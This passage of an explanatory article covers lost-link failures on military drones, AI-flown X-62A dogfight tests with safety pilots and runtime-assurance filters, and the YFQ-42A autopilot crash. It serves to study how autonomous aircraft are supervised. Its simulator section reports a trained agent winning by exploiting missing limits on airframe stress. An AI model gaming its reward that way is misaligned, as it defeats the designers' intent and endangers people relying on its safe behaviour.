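A fighter pilot could have predicted fairly well where the helicopter's wreck would land. Security Magazine reports that the helicopter was flying at 2,000 feet (610 metres). Ignoring air resistance, a wreck falling from that height with a forward speed of 111 km/h would reach the ground in about 11 seconds and travel some 340 metres forward. The wreck of the fast, high-flying jet in the earlier example would travel about 9 km.

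Hitting such a slow target might have been harder. Winnefeld said at the same briefing that the F-16 was fast and "not always ideally suited to every situation". Malenic, in *Northcom Chief Eyes Light-Attack Planes For Homeland Role*, reported that Winnefeld was considering propeller aircraft and helicopters for the job. Winnefeld was discussing a suicide attack on a tax office that February, but his objection also applies to the Fire Scout, a helicopter flying at 111 km/h. The Scorpion crews of 1956 had trouble with a drone more than twice as fast.

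According to Security Magazine, the Navy grounded all six of its Fire Scouts and developed a software change. It expected them to fly again in early September. In its acquisition report at the end of the year, the Department of Defense stated that the programme had "no significant software issues at this time". The report's executive summary did not mention the flight towards Washington. The statement was accurate if the change had worked, but a reader would not have learned from it that the lost-link plan had failed.

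### The X-47B that broke off its landing

The X-47B was an experimental jet the Navy used to test whether uncrewed combat aircraft could operate from carriers. In its most famous emergency, the aircraft kept its link to its operators, but its software still had to begin an emergency procedure before any human gave an order. The published accounts make it fairly clear which decisions the software made and which the operators made.

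On 10 July 2013 an X-47B landed twice on the carrier USS George H.W. Bush, about 70 miles (113 km) off Virginia. On its third approach it was about four miles (6.4 km) behind the ship, with its wheels and tail hook down, when one of its three navigation computers gave a different result from the other two. Breaking Defense's *Navy, Northrop Score Historic First With Successful X-47B Drone Carrier Landing* (2013) quotes the programme manager, Captain Jaime Engdahl, as saying the aircraft was then about two minutes from landing.

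Three computers can settle a disagreement by majority vote, while a disagreement between two shows only that one of them is wrong. If one of the three fails, a fault in either of the remaining two would therefore leave the aircraft with no way to choose between them. The majority can also be wrong if all three computers run the same faulty software or receive the same bad signal.

The X-47B might well have landed safely using the two computers that agreed, but its designers had decided that this left too small a safety margin so close to a carrier. With people and other aircraft nearby, Engdahl said, "you just have to be sure".

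The software itself triggered a wave-off, the Navy's term for breaking off an approach. The jet flew past the ship, reported the fault and waited for instructions. The human testers then decided not to try a third landing that day and sent it to a NASA airfield on Wallops Island, which was closer than Patuxent River, according to sUAS News' *X-47B aborted third landing attempt* (2013). It landed there without further trouble.

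*Drone Glitch Nixed Last Carrier Landing* (2013) differs from other reports in saying that the drone "was told to abort" after the computer failed, which would make the wave-off a human decision. It attributes its account to Rear Admiral Mat Winter, who oversaw the Navy's drone programmes, but other reports of the same briefing cite him as the source for the "autonomous wave off". Defense Media Network (2013) also describes an automatic abort. The first report most likely merged the wave-off with the later order to fly ashore.

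The software had a fairly easy task because the engine and controls worked, and a jet that flies past a carrier can try again or go elsewhere. The team had also practised. NAVAIR's *X-47B returns to Pax River concluding historic carrier demonstration phase* lists 16 approaches over eight months, five of them planned tests of the wave-off. The Navy had never sent an X-47B to a diversion airfield before, but it had people available to decide whether to divert.

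Five days later another X-47B turned back on its way to the ship because of a minor fault in its test instruments, and the carrier then returned to port. FlightGlobal reported that the programme would therefore miss its goal of at least three carrier landings. NAVAIR called the computer fault of 10 July a "minor error", so the wave-off that day may have prevented a safe landing, though this would be a much less serious mistake than a false termination command.

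### The Reaper that took off again by itself

On 22 August 2023 a Reaper returned from an operational mission to Kanoya Air Base in Japan. A pilot and a sensor operator had taken control of it some 16 minutes earlier. They planned an automatic landing, but the aircraft was too high on its approach, so the pilot landed it by hand. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* gives the rest almost second by second:

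| Seconds after touchdown | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The wheels touch the runway and the pilot moves the throttle lever to idle |
| 3 | The uplink fails and the software sets full power |
| 12 | The Reaper takes off again |
| 18 | The uplink returns and the engine drops to idle, matching the pilot's lever |
| 22 | The Reaper stalls and starts to descend |
| 29 | The pilot pushes the lever fully forward and commands a steep climb |
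| 33 | The Reaper hits the runway |

Nobody was hurt, but the Air Force lost an aircraft worth $21.5 million.

The Reaper has a special lost-link routine for high speeds near the ground. It abandons the landing or continues the take-off, to get the aircraft away from people and buildings and let it regain the link in the air. The aircraft climbs to a preset height on a preset heading, usually that of the runway, before it starts its emergency route. At Kanoya the routine worked as intended: it increased power, raised the nose and got the Reaper off the ground.

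Control also returned to the pilot as designed. When the uplink returns, the computer cancels every lost-link step, and if the pilot was flying by hand before the loss, the pilot's controls take effect again. The lever in the ground station was still where the pilot had put it for the landing, so six seconds after leaving the runway, the Reaper had an idling engine and its nose up. It lost speed until its wings no longer produced enough lift (a stall). The pilot's steep climb command made the stall worse.

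The standard procedure for Reaper crews in this situation was to move the throttle lever to match what the software was doing, or to switch off the ground antenna so that the link could not return. This crew had 15 seconds to do either. The recordings show that they knew the aircraft was abandoning the landing, but not that the lost-link routine was responsible.

The board president named two causes, the loss of the uplink and the crew's failure to carry out and check the procedure. The criticism of the crew is fair, but the finding places too little responsibility on the designers. They built a system in which the return of the link could cut engine power while the aircraft was climbing, and the only protection was the crew's memory. The Range Commanders Council rightly ranks procedures and training last among remedies. Inexperience is a poor explanation for the crew's failure, since the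 pilot was an instructor with more than 1,500 hours on the Reaper.

A lost link during landing was also easy to foresee, because the crew had experienced link problems every day of their deployment. A cable to one of the aircraft's antennas was damaged and close to failing completely, although mechanics had replaced it only ten days earlier, and the crew had to use an antenna arrangement less suited to landing. The ground antenna was also misaligned. The manufacturer, General Atomics, could not determine why the uplink came back. It is also still not known why the uplink came back on the Reaper shot down in 2009.

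With hindsight, staying on the runway would have been better. The board president concluded that the crew could have landed safely if the uplink had held. A timer longer than 15 seconds would have kept the routine from starting. But at an assumed 150 km/h, a Reaper would roll about 625 metres in 15 seconds, or somewhat less if it was slowing down, with nobody steering it.

Near the ground, a few seconds without a pilot can be dangerous whether the software stops the aircraft or keeps it going. In another Reaper accident, according to Air Force Special Operations Command, the aircraft lost its downlink during take-off while the pilot was correcting a drift to the left. Once the aircraft was going faster than 50 knots (93 km/h) and no longer detected an uplink, the software continued the take-off. With nobody correcting the drift, the Reaper ran off the left side of the runway, hit a sign and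 caught fire.

### Most autonomous when least supervised

The Department of Defense's 2010 report described the Fire Scout as having "autonomous waypoint navigation with command override capability". When the link failed on 2 August, the helicopter lost the command override but kept the autonomous navigation. For some 20 minutes, its software alone determined where it flew and nobody could correct a mistake, although the software was no more sophisticated than before and had not selected a new goal.

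Official language has tended to play down the fact that these aircraft sometimes act without a pilot's control. In 2010 the Air Force adopted the term "remotely piloted aircraft" for uncrewed aircraft. NASA's *Crash Course*, a book on drone accidents, explains that Air Force officials wanted the FAA to understand that the aircraft were always under positive control. An aircraft that has lost its link does not meet the Air Force's own definition of positive control, however carefully humans wrote its emergency plan.

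The X-47B's success is therefore only limited evidence that lost-link plans work. Its software made one decision, which people could revise, and people made the harder choice of where to land. If the link had also failed, the software would have had to choose the landing site too, with one navigation computer out of action. The Fire Scout and the Reaper had to operate without human help, and the Reaper did so quite well until its pilot's outdated lever setting took effect.

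Three incidents provide little evidence of how often lost-link plans fail. A drone that circles for five minutes and then regains its link seldom makes the news, and The Register noted that crews almost always regain control shortly after a loss. The cases are more useful for showing which moments are dangerous, such as the return of human supervision at Kanoya.

That can happen without any automatic take-off. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Channelized Attention* (2025) describes a drone pilot who regained control after a lost link but kept trying to fix the connection. The camera picture and flight data were available, but the pilot did not notice that the aircraft was slowly descending. The drone lost its link again and flew into the ground.

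One remedy would be to keep the autopilot flying the aircraft until the crew confirms that the crew's own controls are set correctly. The Reaper already had a similar safeguard for automatic flight. If the software had been landing it at Kanoya, the returning uplink would not have restored control to the throttle lever. But a crew that urgently needed to correct the software would first have to confirm its control settings, and the Reaper at Kanoya was in the air for only 21 seconds.

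## Safety pilots and automatic limits on the AI-flown X-62A

The Fire Scout and the Reaper at Kanoya flew without human supervision because a radio link had failed. A pilot on board needs no radio link to take control. The US Air Force therefore tests air-combat AI in the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, where a safety pilot can disconnect the software at any time and fly the jet by hand. The Air Force uses what it learns from these crewed flights to develop the uncrewed fighters now in testing.

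The X-62A, also called VISTA, has been flying since the 1990s. Engineers originally reprogrammed its controls to make it handle like other aircraft, such as a transport or a business jet. According to Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* (2023), the Air Force Research Laboratory spent about $15 million on an upgrade that lets the jet carry AI from different developers. The Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California owns the aircraft.

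### Why the software first flies with people aboard

The AI in these tests is a learned controller, meaning it learned to fly through training instead of following rules written by engineers. Reviewers can check a conventional autopilot rule by rule, but a learned controller consists largely of numbers that nobody can read that way. In The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School, said that neither civil nor military authorities had a procedure for certifying machine learning in systems an aircraft needs to fly safely.

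Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, explains that the Air Force had long kept AI out of flight controls, partly because nothing independent could stop it. A safety pilot provides that independent control and can switch the AI off, so the team keeps the jet and can correct the software. A flight termination system could also stop the AI, but it would destroy the aircraft every time the AI did something dangerous. On 9 December 2022 the X-62A flew with one AI and took off again less than two hours later with a completely different one.

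The drawback of using safety pilots is that two people are aboard if something goes wrong. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that all these flights had counted as "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying. That comparison is less reassuring for mock dogfights, which are dangerous even between human pilots. Valpiani pointed to dozens of mid-air collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the past few decades.

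### What the AI learns in a simulator

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward for good results, such as getting behind an opponent, and a penalty for bad ones. Over many repetitions, a training program adjusts the software to make actions with higher rewards more likely. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* (2025) describes agents (the AI programs that fly the jet) fighting millions of simulated dogfights a day. The best agents then face stronger opponents.

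An agent trained like this learns to do whatever the simulator rewards, which may not be what its designers want from a real aircraft. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron managed the dogfighting programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, he said that the AI consistently beat human pilots in simulations that had no rules against overloading the airframe. It may have won some of those fights with turns that would have broken a real jet. The team added these rules before the first live dogfights.

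Even a simulator with the right rules only approximates how an aircraft and its opponent behave. Gray told Fortune (2024) that until the software flies, "it's all guesswork". After early flights, pilots told Shield AI's engineers that the AI closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, which nobody would have pointed out if the software had run only in a simulator. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb tying closing speed to distance, and the engineers built it into the training.

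Before flight, Shield AI also ground-tested its agents on aircraft hardware. It expected them to win more than 90 per cent of the mock fights they began on the offensive and to lose fewer than 10 per cent of those they began on the defensive. The company set separate safety limits because an agent could meet both targets for fighting skill and still fly into the ground in one simulation out of a thousand.

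### From the AI's command to the control surfaces

Suppose the AI decides to pull the nose up. It runs on a Lockheed Martin computer system called SACS, which supplies it with the jet's speed, height and attitude. The AI might reply with a request for 4 g, a force four times the pilot's weight. In flight tests that Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe, SACS converted requests of this kind into a pitch rate, the speed at which the nose rises. With the wings level, the relation is:

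**pitch rate = (g / V) × (n − cos θ)**

Here *g* is 9.81 m/s², *V* is speed, *n* is the requested number of g and *θ* is the flight path angle. A jet flying level at 250 m/s (900 km/h) and pulling 4 g raises its nose by about 6.7 degrees per second.

The command then enters the VISTA Simulation System, the part of the jet that imitates other aircraft. This system treats the command as one given to the simulated aircraft and passes the resulting motion to the F-16's own flight controls, which move the control surfaces. Chris Cotting, the school's director of research, told Breaking Defense that SACS and the simulation system were "completely independent" of those flight controls. If the experimental software fails, the pilot should therefore still be able to fly the jet as a normal F-16.

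A separate safety system monitors more than 200 limits on the X-62A. If the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the AI. Engineers proved the system in the late 1990s, long before the jet carried AI, and left it unchanged in the upgrade.

Control can therefore return to the people aboard in several ways:

- The safety pilot, a specially trained F-16 instructor in the rear seat, shuts off the AI at any moment for any reason.
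- A safety trip disconnects the AI automatically, stabilises the jet and then hands it to the safety pilot.
- The mock fight ends under a "knock-it-off" rule, for example because a jet has dropped below 10,000 feet (3,050 metres) or come within 1,000 feet (305 metres) of another aircraft.

In a typical flight, the person in the front seat loads the AI from a tablet and oversees it, which leaves the safety pilot free to watch the aircraft. Early in 2023 only three people were qualified for the rear seat.

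Stabilising the jet before the handover avoids the problem that wrecked the Reaper at Kanoya, where control went straight back to a pilot whose throttle lever was in the wrong position. But the pilot has to be patient. Gray said that just after a safety trip, "things still look like they're going bad initially", and then slowly get better. A pilot who takes the stick too early could interfere with a recovery that is working.

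The War Zone describes the safety trips as part of the AI agents and says they also cover collisions and the use of weapons. The Air Current describes a separate, older system, which fits Cotting's description better, though the team may well have put limits in both places. A limit inside the agent can improve its flying, but it may fail if the agent malfunctions.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

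The safety trips are an example of runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it as a filter between the main controller and the machine, designed separately from the controller. The filter does not need to know whether the AI is flying well. A monitor checks whether the aircraft will stay safe, and a simple backup controller that engineers have verified takes over if it will not. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) states the basic switching rule, which looks one step ahead:

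**If the AI's command leads to a safe state, carry it out. Otherwise, carry out the backup's command.**

Defining a safe state is the hard part. A jet 50 metres above its minimum height has not broken the limit, but it may be diving too steeply for any pilot or computer to keep it above that height. A state should count as safe only if the backup manoeuvre, started from there, would return the aircraft to steady flight without breaking a limit. The monitor can check this by calculating the whole recovery in advance, several times a second.

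The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system works on the same principle, with a human flying instead of the AI. It compares the jet's path with the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. This can save a pilot who has lost consciousness in a hard turn.

### How much height a recovery takes

Take a jet diving at 250 m/s at an angle of 30 degrees, with a backup manoeuvre that pulls up at 5 g. The jet follows a curve with a radius of approximately:

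**R = V² / (g × (n − 1)) = 250² / (9.81 × 4) ≈ 1,593 metres**

The jet loses R × (1 − cos 30°), or about 213 metres, before it is level. The radius formula is exact only when the jet is nearly level. The full pitch equation gives about 210 metres, so the simpler formula slightly overestimates the height lost, which is the safer error.

The jet descends at 125 metres per second until the pull-up starts. If an automatic system needs half a second to detect the problem and switch, the jet loses another 62 metres or so, for a total of about 276 metres. If a human needs two seconds to notice, decide and pull, the jet loses another 250 metres, for a total of about 463 metres. Both delays are assumptions, and a pilot who was slow to understand what the AI was doing could easily need longer.

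| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | With a 0.5-second delay | With a 2-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 54 m | 87 m | 184 m |
| 30° | 213 m | 276 m | 463 m |
| 60° | 796 m | 905 m | 1,229 m |

A fixed warning height would therefore be too low for a steep dive or needlessly high for a shallow one. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a comparison of several designs, describes a method that instead calculates how long the main controller can safely continue before the backup has to take over. If the jet in the 30-degree dive is 1,000 metres above its minimum height, an automatic system can leave the AI in control for another 5.8 seconds. A safety pilot with a two-second delay has to start reacting after 4.3 seconds, and has to judge that moment by eye.

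Limits can also conflict. If another rule restricts the jet to 4 g to protect the people aboard, pulling out of the 30-degree dive takes 285 metres instead of the 213 needed at 5 g. A monitor set for a 5 g pull-up would then switch too late.

### A pilot who tried to break the limits

Singletary and colleagues tested a newer form of runtime assurance on the X-62A in September 2024. In 14 tests over five flights, a human pilot stood in for badly behaved AI and deliberately tried to break limits on height, g-force and position. Their system, Guardrails, does not switch abruptly to the backup. It mixes the two commands:

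**command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command**

The backup's share of control is λ = e^(−βh), where *h* is the remaining margin and β is a constant the designers choose. This share rises from nearly 0, far from any limit, to 1 at the edge of the safe region. If β were 0.01 per metre, for example, the backup would have 5 per cent of the control at a margin of 300 metres, 37 per cent at 100 metres and all of it at zero.

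The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, which takes the jet away from a containment boundary without changing its height. At 250 m/s and a 60-degree bank, the turn's radius is about 3.7 km, so a jet flying straight at the boundary has to begin turning at least that far away.

The pilot could not push the jet below 18,700 feet (5,700 metres) or above 22,700 feet (6,900 metres), and it did not cross the boundary. Singletary and colleagues reported success in all 14 tests. The jet did exceed its g limits by fractions of a g, because its controls respond in a more complicated way than the system's simplified model assumed. It also bounced up and down near the height limits while the pilot kept pushing against them.

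The jet lost speed rapidly in some tests. Guardrails had no limit on angle of attack or pitch that might have prevented this, and the designers suggested adding one. The mathematical guarantee covers only the limits programmed into the system, and it depends on the accuracy of the aircraft model.

A human piloted these flights, so they are indirect evidence about AI. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related safety filter that supervised a controller trained by reinforcement learning and steered the aircraft away from another one, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

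### The dogfights of 2022 and 2023

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme first put its AI in control of the X-62A in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory flew its own AI on the same jet that month. The laboratory counted 12 flights in total in a photo caption, while the figures that Breaking Defense collected add up to about 14. All the opponents were simulated. Hefron reported no major problems with DARPA's software, but some differences from the simulations.

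By September 2023 the DARPA team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. It then flew the AI against a human-piloted F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) called these dogfights the first such tests in the air. Hefron would not disclose who won. Kohler, writing for the Air Force, gives 21 as the total number of flights, whereas Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 before the dogfights.

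The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with the two jets flying nose to nose. They came as close as 2,000 feet (610 metres) at 1,200 mph (1,930 km/h). Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the jets flew at Mach 2, but this is much more likely to be their closing speed, since Mach 2 is close to an F-16's top speed and far too fast for a dogfight.

At that speed the jets would cover 610 metres in 1.1 seconds. If they were on a collision course at that distance, a safety pilot who needed two seconds to react would be too late. Moving 300 metres to the side at 5 g takes about three and a half seconds more, not counting the time needed to roll. The pilot would have to notice the danger from about 3 km away, and an automatic system with a half-second delay would have to detect it from about 2.2 km. In a head-on pass, the knock-it-off limit of 305 metres therefore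 cannot prevent a collision by itself. The jets need to be on paths that already miss each other, and the human pilot in the other F-16 can also turn away.

The two jets exchanged data about their positions and movements, which helped the AI. Hefron told The War Zone that DARPA had always planned to use such a link because it expected perception to be difficult. An enemy aircraft would not send its position. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, listed real sensors and uncooperative opponents among the things the X-62A's AI tests had so far left out.

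Kohler said that during the dogfights the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disconnects the AI. Hefron said they had not needed to take control in the earlier flights either. A speaker in DARPA's video said the AI had not violated the training rules, which set out the safety and ethical norms for human pilots.

### Live sensor data and a single-seat fighter

In 2025 an AI agent from the German company Helsing flew a Gripen E, a Swedish fighter, also with a pilot aboard. The Gripen E has only one seat, so the pilot has to supervise the AI and do every other job in the cockpit. In the X-62A, an engineer in the front seat does part of that work.

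The X-62A began to make up for its missing sensors in April 2026, in a series of tests called HAVE HEAT. An infrared pod under the jet tracked a crewed T-38 trainer, and the AI used the pod's data to fly into position against the trainer. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. The company needed three months to integrate the AI and test it on the ground.

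Lockheed Martin called the 27 intercepts successful but did not give the number of attempts or mention any interventions. The count therefore shows that the AI could do the task repeatedly, but not how safely it did so. According to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*, all the jet's test flights have a safety pilot aboard.

Live sensor data also make supervision harder. An infrared sensor can lose a target or misjudge its position, and the AI may then fly towards the wrong place even though it is otherwise working correctly. A monitor that keeps the jets apart needs its own source for the other aircraft's position. If it relies on the same sensor pod as the AI, one bad reading can cause errors in both (a common-cause failure). A test team can avoid this by having the target transmit its position to the monitor but not to the AI. It is unclear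 from the published accounts whether the HAVE HEAT team did so.

The school tested stricter safety rules in a parallel project called HAVE HOLIDAYS. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026), these rules should stop an AI from exceeding limits set by its operators. The project also put another developer's agent on the jet. Limits that do not depend on how an agent was trained become more useful as more developers supply agents.

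Another recent project, Have Remy, tested AI that evades missiles. In a statement quoted by The Aviationist (2026), Lockheed Martin said it had proved that people can safely monitor, understand and control such agents in real time, which is a strong claim to base on a few test flights.

### What a count of zero interventions proves

In 2022 and 2023 the AI made 21 flights without a human stepping in, which is evidence that it was not grossly unsafe. An AI that needed intervention on half of its flights would have had about a one in two million chance of doing this. But one that needed it on one flight in ten would still have had an 11 per cent chance. At 95 per cent confidence, 21 flights can only rule out an intervention rate above about 13 per cent.

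To show through flight tests alone that the AI needs intervention on fewer than one flight in 1,000, the team would need 2,995 flights without one, the same number as for a termination system. The X-62A can fly twice a day, so this would take about 1,500 flying days. The calculation also assumes that every flight tests the same software under similar conditions. DARPA's team reprogrammed the agents almost daily, and each change could have removed a fault or introduced one. The 21 flights therefore show how safely the team developed its AI, but provide much less evidence about the safety of any single version.

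The count also depends on how people define an intervention. Kohler was talking about the pilots' switch and the speaker in the video about training rules, and neither statement clearly covers automatic safety trips. If a trip disconnects the AI before the pilot reaches for the switch, the pilot's count stays at zero even though the AI came close to a limit. A careful test team can also keep the count low by choosing manoeuvres that the AI has already mastered. This is sensible, but it makes a count of zero less impressive. Pilots also had good reason to ask for changes when the AI closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, although by Hefron's account they never had to take over.

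A record of zero interventions is even weaker evidence about the safety pilots, because pilots who never needed to intervene have not shown that they could do so in time. Deliberately triggering the safeguards is a better test. After the upgrade in 2022, the school checked that the jet still returned to its normal controls when it broke a limit, and in 2024 a pilot spent five flights trying to defeat Guardrails. Testers could also challenge the safeguards with a deliberately faulty AI at a safe height and measure how much height the jet loses before it recovers.

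## Testing the first uncrewed fighters, 2025 to 2026

The X-62A has a pilot aboard who can switch off the AI and fly the jet by hand. The uncrewed fighters that the US Air Force began testing in August 2025 have no cockpit, so people can correct them only by radio. They belong to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, under which the Air Force wants to buy jets that fly alongside crewed fighters and take orders from a human. In the first 15 months of flight tests, one jet crashed just after take-off, and each of the two types under test fired a missile.

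### Two prototypes from two companies

In April 2024, the Air Force chose General Atomics, which also makes the Reaper, and Anduril, a newer defence company, to build prototypes. General Atomics built the YFQ-42A, which it now calls Vengeance, and Anduril built the YFQ-44A, which it now calls Fury. The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A on 31 October, according to Losey (2025), in *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*.

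Anduril said it went from a blank sheet of paper to a flying aircraft in 556 days. Counted back from the first flight, that period began in late April 2024, when the Air Force made its choice, but the design is older. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, explains that Anduril based it on a drone meant to play the enemy in pilot training.

Both types will mainly be used for air-to-air combat (Trevithick, 2026, *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*), and they will also extend the reach of a crewed fighter's sensors. In June 2026 Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's purchases of fighters, told reporters that the drones had met the goal of costing a third as much as an F-35A. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) puts the average price of an F-35A at about $83 million,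 so a drone would cost about $28 million.

### Who was in control on the first flights

Anduril delayed the YFQ-44A's first flight so that the jet could fly it semi-autonomously. Jason Levin, the company's head of engineering for these aircraft, said afterwards that there was "no operator with a stick and throttle flying the aircraft behind the scenes", and that this was true of every taxi and flight test.

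Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) describes the two layers of software that replace the stick and throttle in the YFQ-42A. If an operator orders the jet to intercept another aircraft, the mission autonomy, often called the "AI pilot", turns that order into manoeuvres, such as a left turn and a climb. The flight autonomy, which includes the autopilot, then works out how to move the control surfaces so that the jet turns and climbs without stalling or breaking. Different companies can write the two layers. General Atomics wrote its own autopilot, while Shield AI and Collins Aerospace have been developing mission software for the programme.

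The YFQ-42A took longer to reach this stage. Military Times (2026) reported the jet's first semi-autonomous mission, with software from Collins, in February 2026, six months after its first flight. The jet carried out commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours. The operator could presumably have ordered it to stop its task or return.

Losey does not say who could have intervened on the YFQ-44A's first flight. Someone almost certainly could have, since an operator without a stick can still order a jet to turn back or land. But the order has to pass through at least part of the software the operator is trying to correct. The safety pilot's switch in the X-62A avoids this problem.

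In early April 2026, members of the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, rather than engineers or test pilots, flew the YFQ-44A from Edwards. The Air Force wanted to work out how a front-line unit would deploy and maintain such jets. The flights were also a useful check on supervision, because people who did not build the software are less likely to recognise its faults.

### The crash of 6 April 2026

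At about 1 pm on 6 April, a YFQ-42A took off from an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert and crashed shortly afterwards. Nobody was injured. The company issued its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) the same day, pausing its test flights and declining to speculate about the cause.

General Atomics explained the crash when YFQ-42A flights resumed on 21 May, six and a half weeks after the accident. Its *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) describes the crashed aircraft as a total loss and attributes the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". Engineers changed the software, the company and the Air Force reviewed the accident together, and the responsible technical authorities approved the change.

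*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026) quotes David Alexander, General Atomics' president, as saying at an air show in Berlin that the company's standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties and 9.3 million hours. That autopilot was designed for drones that fly gently for hours, but the YFQ-42A needed one that could handle hard turns without overloading the airframe. The company wrote a new autopilot, which had made only about 43 flights by the time of the interview.

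The fault was therefore in the autopilot, the layer that keeps the aircraft flying, and the published finding does not implicate the AI pilot above it. A conventional remotely piloted jet with the same autopilot could have crashed in the same way. The older autopilot's long record gave no assurance about the new one, because it came from different software on aircraft that manoeuvre much less.

### How a wrong weight misleads a working autopilot

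Trimble describes the new autopilot as a "non-linear inversion" design. A mathematical model of an aircraft ordinarily uses the positions of the control surfaces to predict how the aircraft will move. An inversion autopilot runs such a model backwards to calculate the control positions that would produce the desired movement.

For raising or lowering the nose, the calculation is roughly:

**turning force needed from the controls = I × a − M**

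Here *I* is the aircraft's resistance to being rotated, *a* is how quickly its rotation should speed up, and *M* is the moment, or turning force, that the rest of the aircraft already produces, measured in newton metres. *I* depends on the aircraft's weight and how it is distributed. *M* depends on how far the centre of gravity is from the point where the lift acts.

A hypothetical 5,000 kg jet is perfectly balanced in its software's model, but its real centre of gravity is 10 cm further forward. The autopilot calculates that it needs no turning force from the controls to hold the nose steady. But the lift acts 10 cm behind the real centre of gravity and pushes the nose down with a turning force of 5,000 × 9.81 × 0.1, or about 4,900 newton metres. If the jet's moment of inertia, *I*, is 20,000 kg m², a plausible figure for its size, the nose drops 7 degrees in the first second and is then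 rotating at 14 degrees per second.

A wrong weight in the software causes a similar error in the jet's height. If the jet weighs 6,000 kg but the software uses 5,000 kg, the autopilot commands a sixth less lift than the jet needs. The jet then accelerates downwards at 1.6 metres per second squared and loses 20 metres in five seconds.

In practice an autopilot also measures the aircraft's movement and corrects any deviation. Its gyroscopes would detect the dropping nose within a fraction of a second, and in cruising flight the correction would often be enough. It can still fail if it uses the same wrong figures, if the control surfaces have already reached their limits, or if the ground is too close. A centre of gravity too far back is worse because it can make the aircraft unstable. Any small movement of the nose then grows by itself, and corrections designed for a stable aircraft may be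 too weak or too late.

The protective limits can also be wrong. Alexander explained that the autopilot restricts the commands and adjusts those limits to the aircraft's speed. The lowest speed at which an aircraft can fly rises with the square root of its weight. If a jet is 20 per cent heavier than the weight set in its software, that speed is about 9.5 per cent higher, for example 219 km/h instead of 200 km/h. An autopilot with too small a margin could then command liftoff before the jet is fast enough to fly.

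None of this would appear as a fault on the operator's screen, because the control surfaces would move where the autopilot sends them, the link would be up, and the arithmetic would be correct apart from its starting figures. Three voting computers, like those on the X-47B, would produce matching results if all three used the same wrong weight, so the vote would not detect the error.

General Atomics has not said which way the figures were wrong or how the error brought the jet down, and Alexander did not explain this to Trimble. It is also unclear whether the software miscalculated the figures from good data or received bad data. An autopilot has to update the figures throughout a flight because burning fuel makes an aircraft lighter and can move its centre of gravity. The examples above show how such an error can crash an aircraft, but they do not establish what happened on 6 April.

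Two checks could catch the error before take-off. The load on each wheel of the parked aircraft gives its weight and balance, and its acceleration during the take-off run provides a second check on its weight. With 20,000 newtons of thrust, ignoring drag and friction, a 5,000 kg jet should gain 4 metres per second every second, and a 6,000 kg jet only 3.3. Software could compare the expected and measured acceleration and brake if they differ while the jet is still on the runway. A backup controller could also help in the air, but not if it took its weight figure from the same calculation as the autopilot, because a single error would then affect both (a common-cause failure).

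### Why nobody could have helped at that height

The height at which the YFQ-42A got into trouble is not public. A jet flying 100 metres up at 80 metres per second (288 km/h) would hit the ground in two and a half seconds if its nose dropped to 30 degrees below the horizon. An operator who needed two seconds to notice and react would have 20 metres of height left, and pulling out of the dive at 2 g would take 87 metres. In a 15-degree dive, the same reaction and pull-up would use about 64 metres in total, so the operator could just save the jet.

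Even then, an operator's order to climb would not help, because the same autopilot would calculate the control positions from the same wrong weight and balance figures. The jet would need a separate set of control rules that did not depend on those figures, and it would have to switch to them almost instantly.

A fighter flying alongside would not have helped either. Its pilot could have warned the ground crew that the jet was going down, but they would have learned this a second or two later anyway. A missile would only have broken up an aircraft that was already about to crash. A flight termination system can make an aircraft fall sooner, but wreckage released at a height of 100 metres and a forward speed of 80 metres per second still travels about 360 metres before it lands. The lost-link plan would not have started, because the link had not failed.

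On the day of the crash, General Atomics spokesman C. Mark Brinkley said that "established procedures and safeguards worked as intended". He did not name them, and the company did not yet know why its aircraft had crashed. The most important safeguard was probably taking off in a desert, which protected people without depending on the autopilot or on anyone reacting.

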